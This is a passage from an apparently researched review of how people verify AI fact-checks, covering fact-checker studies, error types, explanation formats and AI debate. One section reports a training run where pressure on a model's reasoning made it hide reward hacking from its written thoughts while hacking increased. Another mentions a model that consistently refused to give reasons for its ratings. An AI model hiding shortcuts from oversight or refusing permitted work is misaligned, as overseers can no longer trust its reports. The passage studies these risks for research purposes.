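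It is less clear that fact-checkers refuse tools whose results come without an explanation. Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024), in *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, interviewed 17 professionals at four fact-checking organisations in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and found that a lack of transparency made people cautious but did not determine whether they adopted a tool. The head of the Danish newsroom, for example, received a feed of possible claims from Facebook without knowing how the algorithm chose them. In Finland, limited staff and money were a more obvious obstacle. Rules also differed. The Danish organisation did not allow generative AI to gather evidence, while some Norwegian fact-checkers used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to collect sources.

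The Nordic evidence on generative AI is fairly thin. Dierickx and colleagues held most of their interviews in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They spoke to six people about generative AI in the winter of 2023–24, in conversations of four to 12 minutes. Yet their finding fits what participants in *Show Me the Work* said about their own habits. People can sincerely want an explanation and still work without one. The Polish fact-checker who examines deepfakes, for example, called it "bizarre" that she and her colleagues use detection tools they do not understand, "just because they look fine".

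The four studies sampled similar kinds of fact-checkers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. All four research teams recruited largely from organisations that belong or have belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code already requires open sources and methods. According to *Participant demographics, data collection, and limitations* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), an appendix to the Community Notes article, participants in that study also had to be using generative AI at work already. This excluded fact-checkers who had tried these tools and given them up, perhaps because they kept finding errors.

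### What 103 journalists rated

Interviews about imagined tools leave open how journalists would respond to a real one. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, built a system that shows its intermediate work, and in 2025 reported how 103 journalists had rated it. The system works as follows:

1. An LLM turns the claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five written as if the claim were true and five as if it were false, and gives a reason for each question.
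2. A search engine looks for ten web pages per question. The system excludes fact-checking sites, some unreliable sites and anything published after the claim.
3. The system summarises the pages, and an LLM answers each question "yes", "no" or "unverified" from the summaries.
4. A separate program counts the answers in each set of five and converts the counts into a verdict on a scale from "pants on fire" to "true".
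5. An LLM writes an article from the questions, the summaries and the verdict.

Checking the claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying certain unemployment benefits during the pandemic involves separate questions, including whether it was the last and whether records show that another state started later. This gives a verifier specific answers to test. These answers are also closer to what led to the verdict than the article, which the LLM writes afterwards.

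The researchers recruited the journalists through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Nearly all (93%) had fact-checking experience. They read a description of the process, looked at a diagram and a worked example, and rated how explainable, transparent and trustworthy the process was. For five claims, they then rated the ten questions, the AI's answers to two of them, and the final summary and verdict. They also compared the AI's summaries with those by human fact-checkers.

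The journalists rated the process fairly well. About 92% found it at least adequately explainable, and 93% found it at least adequately trustworthy. The ten questions received the highest average score, 3.86 on a five-point scale. The journalists rated the selection and validation of sources lower, with 83% finding it at least adequately transparent. In their comments, they asked for clear criteria for choosing sources and assessing their bias, much as the interviewed fact-checkers had.

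When participants compared the AI's summary with a human one, they found the two factually in line in 67% of evaluations, but rated the AI's equally or more credible and rigorous in 81%. If both figures cover the same evaluations, then in at least 14% of them a journalist found the AI's summary no less credible than the human one even though the two disagreed on the facts. The human summary is not necessarily correct in these cases, but a high credibility rating clearly does not rule out a factual discrepancy.

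Altoe and colleagues also present the ratings as a check on whether the system invents things. The ratings could serve that purpose only if the journalists could recognise an invention, and none of the ratings required them to open a source. The system did make errors. In a test on claims from three fact-checking organisations, its final version came within one step of the human verdict only 70% of the time, even after the researchers had removed claims about images and claims that nobody could verify. Because the scores are averaged across all the claims, they don't show whether journalists gave lower ratings to the material behind a wrong verdict.

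The interviews have the same gap. Fact-checkers said what they want and what they would trust, and their requests make sense because each one would give a verifier something to check. But none of these researchers gave people a mix of right and wrong AI fact-checks and counted how many of the wrong ones they accepted. So the interviews don't show whether a search log, for example, would lead a verifier to a missing source or only make a bad fact-check look thorough.

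## Where AI fact-checks go wrong and what would reveal each error

The information a verifier needs depends on where the error arose. A search log can help a verifier find a source that the AI missed, but it doesn't help when the AI found the right document and misquoted it. The table lists six places where an AI fact-check can fail.

| Error | What would reveal it | What the verifier could still miss |
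|---|---|---|
| The AI misreads the claim or splits it badly | The original wording in context, beside the AI's restatement and its list of sub-claims | A misreading that the verifier shares |
| The AI never finds the decisive evidence | The search record, or an independent search | Evidence that is offline, unpublished or known only to experts |
| The source is weak or out of date | The publisher, the date and the record the source relies on | An error in a good source; several sources that copied one original |
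| The source does not say what the AI attributes to it | The exact passage and its surroundings, beside the AI's statement | A mistake in the source itself |
| The verdict does not follow from the evidence | Each step from passage to verdict, and any change that software made to the verdict afterwards | An assumption that nobody wrote down |
| The verdict is right but the stated reasons are wrong | Each reason separately, with its passage | Whether those reasons produced the verdict |

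### Misreading the claim

The windmill claim is about what "a windmill could" do. In the explanation supporting its verdict, the AI instead rejects the claim that "all windmills" never generate enough energy. That version is far easier to refute, because a single good site is enough. Warren and colleagues displayed both the original claim and the explanation, so participants could have noticed the change. The AI's reading is defensible, but the AI doesn't mention that the claim can be read another way.

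A bad split can do more damage. If a system reduced the poster to the question of whether Homer-Dixon wrote the sentence, it could answer correctly without checking the claim about energy. A misreading can also spoil the search. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a study of AI judges that can consult web results, lists errors that remain after a search, including some where an ambiguous question leads to queries that miss the relevant evidence. To find the cause of such poor results, a verifier needs to see how the AI restated the claim.

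### Missing evidence

A verifier can't tell from the evidence on the screen whether the AI missed other evidence. Suppose the AI had searched for the windmill sentence word for word and found only pages that repeat it. It might have returned "True" with two supporting passages, quoted accurately and with working links, and the verdict would follow from them. To discover the problem, a verifier would have to see that the AI had searched only for the poster's own words, or run a new search on how long turbines take to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

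In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of AI fact-checking depends on the search for evidence. Their system, built on a small version of the Qwen 3.5 model, checked 293 claims from three public datasets under two conditions. In one, it searched only passages that the datasets' annotators had marked as evidence, so it could hardly miss them, and its accuracy ranged from 65% to 81% across the datasets. In the other, it searched the full source material, which was about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for real-world claims, an archive of web pages for each claim. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full material.

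Missed evidence does not explain the whole fall. Among the Wikipedia claims, the loss was in those that the datasets label "not enough information", which had no decisive passage to find. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the real-world claims, but for 33 of these the archive contained none of the cited pages. Other pages might have settled some of those 33 claims, but a log of search terms would not have revealed that the cited pages were missing. The record therefore has to identify the collection the AI searched as well as its queries.

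A long log doesn't prove that a search was good, either. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried versions of the system that planned follow-up questions or chose their own searches. With the small collections, these made two to nine times as many calls to the model without a consistent gain in accuracy. With the full collections, none of the versions they tried recovered the loss. The version that chose its own searches often repeated itself, which a verifier could see in a log. In the small collections, 99 of its 193 investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated an earlier action.

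The AI can also answer "not enough information" when the search has already found the evidence it needs. With the small collections, the basic system gave this answer for 34 claims that were actually true or false, and in 33 of those cases the model had been given the complete evidence. That share is high partly because the collections contained little else. Still, a verifier who gets this verdict should read the passages before looking for new ones.

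For some claims, more searching won't help. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that a search agent may be unable to identify AI-written falsehoods that cite real institutions unless someone consults experts or obtains non-public data.

### Weak and outdated sources

Another claim in the windmill experiment was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, which the AI judged true with 73% certainty. Both of its documents come from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags and so have a commercial reason to stress the plastic in other brands. Warren and colleagues had withheld the names of sources and told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. The companies' names remained in the text, so an alert reader could have noticed this commercial interest, but a label with the publisher's name would have made it obvious.

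The windmill documents gave readers less information. Without the names PolitiFact and Science Feedback, a verifier could easily miss that both passages come from fact-checks. The excerpts also had no dates. The payback time of "three years or less" dates from 2009, and a scientist on the Science Feedback page gives a much shorter one. The older figure doesn't change this verdict, but it could lead to a wrong one if the claim were about how long payback takes.

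### Statements the source does not support

The second windmill document is a single sentence in which Science Feedback says that analysing the energy used in production "does not show that it's greater than the electricity produced" over the turbine's life. The AI wrote that this "confirms" that turbines produce more energy than went into building them. That claim is true, and the full Science Feedback page supports it with figures, but the quoted sentence does not. Failing to show that production uses more energy than the turbine generates doesn't show that it uses less. A verifier can catch this error by reading the passage and the AI's sentence side by side.

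Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, looked for errors of this kind in a task that resembles investigative reporting. They collected 300 documents, nearly all news articles and legal documents, on the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them, five questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. The tools received 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

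Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they described a document in a way its text did not justify, for example as "written for a general audience", or presented someone's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view, given at a hearing, of the dangers of TikTok. In one answer, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

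The study covered 40 answers on one topic and had one annotator, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they occur, and these tools have changed since. It suggests that, besides checking names and figures, the verifier has to find out who made a statement and whether the document argues for it or only mentions it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a source can exist without supporting the text, so checking whether a link works is a separate task.

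Newer systems divide the work among several AI agents, which creates more places where a statement can depart from its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems, in which some agents search and take notes and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. The researchers sampled sentences from each agent's output and had an LLM label each one by comparing it with what that agent had received. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the LLM gave the same label 76% of the time.

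Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, the agent that extracted snippets from single pages erred in 3.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 62% when AI-Q summarised all the results of a search together. The 62% includes missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements, whereas a snippet counted as an error only if it had lost necessary context. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose at the orchestrator, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements. A verifier should therefore compare the final text with the original passage, because the intermediate notes may be wrong and the final text can contain errors even when the notes are right.

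### When the verdict does not follow

The AI's own evidence does not support its verdict on tea bags. One document answers the question of whether tea bags contain plastic with "Yes, but not all tea bags", and the other says "some tea bags" can contain microplastics, so neither supports a claim about all tea bags. A verifier who reads these passages can reject the verdict without searching for more evidence.

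It is harder to judge whether the evidence supports the verdict on the windmill claim. The AI quotes evidence that poorly placed windmills may never generate as much energy as it took to build them, which fits the claim. It then concludes that the claim is false without explaining why the good sites matter more. The AI doesn't say that it read the claim as being about wind power in general. If it had, a verifier could have accepted or disputed that reading.

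Sometimes the model's reasoning is sound but its verdict is wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The model reasoned that this evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule found no supporting passage behind that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". A verifier who saw only the final answer would probably suspect that the search had failed. Showing the reasoning and the model's original verdict would make the actual mistake obvious.

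Developers add such rules to stop a system from issuing verdicts it cannot back up. In this study, the rules produced 18 of the 34 wrong "not enough information" answers. On the real-world claims, they lowered accuracy by six percentage points to 65%, slightly less than the 66% a system would score by answering "refuted" every time. The model was small, and the researchers had used the same claims during development, so the figures may not apply to other systems. But when the researchers gave fixed sets of evidence to ten models from eight families, they again found models that declined to decide and rules that overturned verdicts.

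Verdicts also vary by chance. When the researchers ran the basic system a second time with identical input, the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Readers can't detect this from a written explanation, because the model can write a coherent argument for whichever verdict it reaches.

Models also break rules they have just stated correctly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines a poker-playing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that had to write out its estimates and the rule it was applying. In one case it estimated its equity, or expected share of the pot, at 0.42. Its rule called for a raise above about 0.22, but it did not raise, citing "marginal strength". Misapplied reasoning of this kind was one of three sources of error of comparable size. An observer could identify it because the agent had written out both the rule and the numbers. If an AI fact-checker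 wrote out its definition of "false" and applied it to the windmill, a human verifier could check its reasoning in the same way.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

When a verdict seems right, verifiers have less reason to check the reasoning behind it, but bad reasoning can lead to a wrong verdict on the next claim. *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (Tai, Patni and colleagues, 2025) examined 415 items that US state legislators shared on Facebook in 2020 and 2021, all from websites with a poor record for accuracy. Human coders found that about 65% of the items were misleading or of low credibility. The researchers then asked five models to rate each item's credibility from 1 to 5 and give their most important reasons. One model consistently refused to give reasons when given the main prompt, and the others occasionally declined to rate an item or explain a rating.

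OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising credible and misleading items. The researchers then read all of its explanations and sorted the reasons. The level of detail came up 315 times, the quality of references 176 times, biased language 170 times and the reputation of the website 99 times. Misleading framing, which the researchers regard as a large part of misinformation, came up only 24 times, and all 24 of those items were of low credibility.

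GPT-4o had no web search in this study, so it could not check details against sources. It tended to treat details and direct quotations as signs of credibility, which would make a falsehood written in a sober style seem more credible. The windmill poster has both, since it gives precise weights of materials and quotes a named author. Current systems can look such things up, so the study is a poor guide to their accuracy. But a system with search can still give bad reasons. In the windmill experiment, the AI had evidence and still treated a headline about who wrote the sentence as proof about energy.

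Tai and colleagues could count only the reasons that GPT-4o wrote down. Whether those reasons determined its ratings is a separate question.

### Why written reasoning may not be faithful

In a position paper of July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give three reasons to doubt that a model's explanation of its own answer is faithful:

- The model has no access to the internal process that produced the answer. It generates the explanation in the same way as any other text.
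- Asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the explanation and the decision are not separate.
- Models tend to agree with users, invent things and reproduce biases, any of which can lead to a coherent but misleading justification.

In the windmill example, a reader may be unable to tell how the model reached "False", because the explanation could read the same in each of three cases. The model may have copied the label "Factually Inaccurate", which begins the Science Feedback sentence in the evidence. It may have remembered fact-checks of the poster from its training data. In either of those cases, it would have written its points about good and bad sites after reaching the verdict. Or it may have reached the verdict by weighing those points.

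One way to test whether a passage affected the verdict is to remove it and run the model again. If the model still answered "False" with the same certainty without the PolitiFact excerpt, an explanation based on that excerpt would look doubtful. But Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for LLMs. Answers can vary between runs and change with trivial edits such as a missing comma, so a changed verdict does not prove that the passage mattered.

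Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

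In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Anyone who judged the first model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more. The report does not present this as a test of fact-checking, but the same risk applies there. If developers penalised an AI fact-checker for writing that it had copied another site's verdict, it might learn to copy without mentioning it.

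### What a verifier can still test

Without knowing how the model reached "False," a verifier can check whether PolitiFact wrote that a good site could repay its energy in three years or less. If the passage contains that statement and the statement is relevant to the claim, the verifier has a reason, independent of the model's honesty, to accept the verdict.

Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are compatible if the verifier acts on what the sources establish and gives no weight to the model's account of its reasoning. Professional fact-checkers disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful, but either side could work this way.

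Checking that quotations are accurate won't catch every error, because a model can build a misleading case from accurate quotations. According to one of the tea companies' documents, a single tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastics. An explanation could quote that sentence correctly but omit the words "not all tea bags" from the same page. The verifier would have to read the text around the quotation to find them. If the qualification were in a document the AI never retrieved, the verifier would have to search elsewhere.

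*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) defines "error verifiability" as whether a model's justification lets readers correctly judge if its answer is right. Existing models did poorly on this with both human and LLM readers. The researchers improved it for factual questions by adding the results of external fact-checking, which supplied information the model could not provide itself.

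## Written explanations for one side or both sides

When an AI fact-check reaches a wrong verdict, its written explanation may help a verifier notice a flaw and reject the verdict, or may convince them to approve it. To find out which happens more often, experimenters give people explanations from an AI that is sometimes wrong and count how many of its wrong answers they accept. Some researchers have also tried debates between two AI systems and explanations that argue for both sides.

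### Five displays for the same claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and asked each to judge 20 claims true or false without searching the internet. Half the claims were true. The claims were hard because they came from a dataset whose contributors used Wikipedia to write claims that would fool other people, and the researchers kept only those that took at least two sentences of evidence to check.

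Each participant saw one of five displays. One group saw only the claim. A second group also saw the ten Wikipedia passages that a search model had ranked as most relevant. A third saw the claim with an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and a fourth saw it with two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation, with citations linking the two. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations from the ten passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

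| Display | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Only the two displays with a one-sided explanation included the AI's verdict, so for these the last column is the error detection rate. For the other displays, the claims are also grouped by whether the AI's verdict was right, even though participants never saw it. This makes the rows comparable, which matters because the AI tended to fail on harder claims. People with no help were right about 61% of the claims the AI got right, but only 49% of those it got wrong.

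Participants who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they were no more suspicious of the wrong ones. But the average participant saw only four or five wrong verdicts, so these rates are imprecise. Si and colleagues describe the fall from 49% with the claim alone to 35% with an explanation as significant, but a two-sided t-test on their published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.10. The same test gives p ≈ 0.03 for the gap between passages (54%) and explanations (35%). The evidence that explanations are worse than passages for exposing errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are worse than no help.

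None of this was visible in overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with the claim alone. People took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages, so an organisation that looked only at accuracy and speed would have chosen the explanations.

Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. Participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, and their accuracy on the AI's errors was 43%. That accuracy is between the results for explanations alone and passages alone, but neither difference is statistically clear.

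### How people noticed a wrong explanation

Participants wrote down how they reached each decision. Among those who had only the explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. A participant noticed that these details agreed with the claim.

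Such contradictions are a convenient clue, but verifiers cannot count on them. GPT-3.5 often argued consistently for a wrong verdict, and a more capable model can too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Participants in the study by Si and colleagues depended much less on contradictions when they also had the passages. They gave the passages as their reason in 64% of correct rejections and self-contradiction in 16%.

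People who accepted a wrong explanation often said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was faulty. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

Participants also rejected correct explanations, usually because they were guessing or relying on something they thought they knew. One believed a false claim about a music room for prisoners at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour. When passages were on the screen, participants usually made this mistake because they misread the evidence. One accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, despite finding only a couple of the tours in the passages. ChatGPT had listed nine tours and explained that the evidence did not support eleven.

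### How accurate the AI has to be

Explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so their average effect depends on how often the AI is right. If p is again the AI's own accuracy, the expected accuracy of a person is:

with an explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

with passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

The two lead to equal average accuracy when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), where p is how often the AI is right. This gives p = 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%. Explanations lead to higher average accuracy only if the AI is right more often than that. The AI in the experiment was right 78% of the time, so average accuracy was slightly higher with explanations.

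This calculation assumes that the four rates stay fixed as the AI improves, but they probably would not. People who rarely meet an error may read less carefully, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. The rates are also uncertain. The advantage of explanations when the AI is right, 87% against 79%, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). If the true advantage were four percentage points instead of eight, the break-even point would be 83%.

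Average accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If an AI that is right 95% of the time checks 1,000 claims, it gets 50 wrong. At the rates above, people reading explanations would accept about 33 of those errors, and people reading passages would reach the same wrong answer on 23. But the passage readers would get about 200 of the other 950 claims wrong, compared with 124 for the explanation readers. If publishing a wrong verdict is five times as harmful as holding back a correct one, the break-even point rises from 70% to 92%.

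Using average accuracy to justify a one-sided explanation has another problem. The AI alone scored 78%, more than people achieved with either its explanations or the passages. At these rates, people with explanations outscore both people with passages and the AI alone only if the AI is right between about 70% and 73% of the time. If the AI is less accurate than that, people do better with passages, and if it is more accurate, they would score higher by approving everything, which would catch no errors.

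### Adding arguments against the answer

An explanation for both sides is meant to stop readers from simply following the AI. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it raised readers' accuracy on claims the AI got wrong from 35% with a one-sided explanation to 56%, but lowered their accuracy on claims the AI got right from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant. By the same calculation as before, the one-sided explanation gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than 60% of the time.

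Participants most often decided by judging which side argued better (42% of their stated reasons). In another 27%, they noticed that both sides supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. When it did argue well for the wrong side, readers had little basis for choosing between the explanations. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranks third, and the one against put him fifth. A reader has to look up his rank to know which is right.

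People who saw the passages instead of two-sided explanations were about as accurate on claims the AI got wrong (54% against 56%) and somewhat more accurate on claims it got right (79% against 73%). The experiment therefore gives no reason to choose two-sided explanations over the passages for the sake of accuracy.

Palod and colleagues tested explanations in a setting where people could not easily check the answer. They recruited high school graduates through Prolific and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and half were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

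Five groups of 25 people each saw a different display. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, and another saw the answer with a summary of the trace written by a different model. For the remaining two groups, a third model wrote an explanation afterwards, giving either only reasons why the answer was correct or reasons on both sides. To write a one-sided explanation, the model had to defend the answer whether or not it was right, much like the CheckThat! system that writes an article for a verdict it is given.

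| Display | Correct answers accepted | Error detection rate | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 46% | Not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 42% | 83% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 53% | 72% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 64% |

Because half the answers were wrong, doubling the accuracy and then subtracting the share of correct answers accepted should give the error detection rate. This gives almost the same figures: 42% for one-sided explanations, 53% for two-sided ones and 47% for the answer alone.

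Two-sided explanations have the highest rate, as they did in the earlier experiment, but the differences are too small for a study of this size to establish. Each display had about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A simple test on those numbers gives p ≈ 0.12 when comparing two-sided with one-sided explanations, and p ≈ 0.3 when comparing two-sided explanations with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues write that explanations and traces "significantly" increased false trust, but report no significance test with their results.

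They also conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but their figures show an increase only for correct answers. People who saw a trace accepted 75% of the correct answers, compared with 60% for people who saw the answer alone, while both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Traces gave the same overall accuracy as two-sided explanations, about 60%, because people accepted more correct answers, without catching more errors.

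The helpfulness ratings suggest that asking verifiers which display they prefer is a poor way to choose one. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated one-sided explanations best, although a different model had written those afterwards, and rated the actual reasoning traces worst. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. A trace that readers cannot follow may sometimes be a sign that the model's reasoning went wrong.

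The quality of the counterargument probably matters too. For one calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, the reasons against the answer only listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result. They identified no mistake in the AI's work, so a reader who could not do the calculation would have learned little from them. Factual claims give a model more material for a counterargument. For the windmill claim, one side could cite Hughes's remark about poor locations and the other his figure for good ones. A verifier who read both would see that the verdict depends on how they interpret the claim.

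Science problems also differ from fact-checks because most participants could not solve the problem and had no document to consult, whereas a verifier can often open a source. The study is most relevant to technical claims that a verifier does not understand well enough to check.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Without that help, the person has to trust the AI or ignore it. Fok and Weld offer this as a reason why explanations so often fail. Their demanding standard is that the person and the AI together should do better than either would alone. Neither the explanations nor the passages met it in the experiment with ChatGPT.

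Their main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a way out. To check a bare "yes", a person has to solve the maze, but if the AI draws the route, the person only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. A complete route that crosses no walls confirms the AI's answer, but one that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because there may still be another way out.

Some factual questions are like the maze. A sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighting text works less well for deciding whether a film review is positive. An AI might highlight the praise for the special effects, but the reader would still have to read the whole review to learn that the critic disliked the film. Fact-checks contain both kinds of question. A page from *Carbon Shift* can settle who wrote the sentence on the windmill poster, but no single passage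 can settle whether "False" is a fair verdict on it.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing just the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect.

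The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the experiments had produced their results. Knowing that an explanation had worked could have made it look easier to check. Their argument is also close to being true by definition, and they acknowledge that it may seem self-evident. It is still useful because many designers aim instead for faithfulness, which means revealing how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when a person has to make a single decision.

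The experiment with ChatGPT suggests that giving people the means to verify an answer is not enough for them to catch its errors. Participants who had both the passages and an explanation citing them could check what ChatGPT had written, but they caught only 43% of its errors. The theory is consistent with this result because it treats verification as a matter of degree and takes effort into account. Ten passages averaging 188 words are a lot to read for one claim. In almost a fifth of cases, the passages also lacked some of the evidence needed, so even a careful reader could not have determined from them whether the claim was true.

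Palod and colleagues argue that people who can verify an answer don't need the explanation, so experiments should test people who cannot. If a larger study confirmed that two-sided explanations help such people catch errors, it would suggest that an explanation can be useful without making the answer verifiable. Fok and Weld could reply that weighing two arguments is itself a partial check. They discuss a similar case, in which someone must decide which of three exits from a maze is nearest. They conjecture, but did not test, that drawing the shortest route to one exit would not help much, while drawing the shortest route to all three would. By the same logic, a verifier choosing between "false" and "misleading" would need to see the best case for each.

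People can also catch an error without verifying the answer, as they did when ChatGPT contradicted itself. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can reveal a serious flaw, such as when an AI that looks for lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung. But they expect such cases to be rare because an AI's reasons for a wrong answer are often plausible.

Fok and Weld also object to counting every accepted error as overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case. They would judge reliance by what the person could reasonably expect at the time. This is a fair way to judge a verifier's conduct, but an organisation that wants to know whether its review stage stops false verdicts still has to count the ones that get through.

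### Debates between AI systems

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person decides between them. Each side can respond to the other, which isn't possible when the two explanations are written separately. Researchers proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their human judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

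In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations of claims about COVID-19. They chose 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim true or false, then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or consulted a single copy that argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The AIs cited reference sources, and participants could ask them questions.

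Participants were right 63% of the time before a debate and 70% afterwards (448 debates). With the single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61% to 60% (448 sessions). The advantage of debate was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

In the published figures, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% in sessions where the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% in sessions where it was wrong. When the adviser supported a mistake that participants had already made, only 19% of them ended up with the right answer. The model was newer than GPT-3.5 and participants could question it, yet the pattern was much the same as for one-sided explanations.

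The comparison with debate therefore depends on how often the single adviser is right. If the rates stayed fixed, average accuracy would be higher with the single adviser than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. This is also the break-even point for explanations and passages, but the match is probably a coincidence because the two studies used different claims, models and procedures. A study in which the adviser is wrong half the time clearly favours debate more than ordinary use of an accurate AI would.

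*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics in which few people are experts, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Its experiments involved 507 people. In the main comparison, each person chose between two statements, read a debate or consulted a single adviser, and then chose again.

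Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Of these, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 changed the other way, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 80 people with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, with 16 changing to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after a debate.

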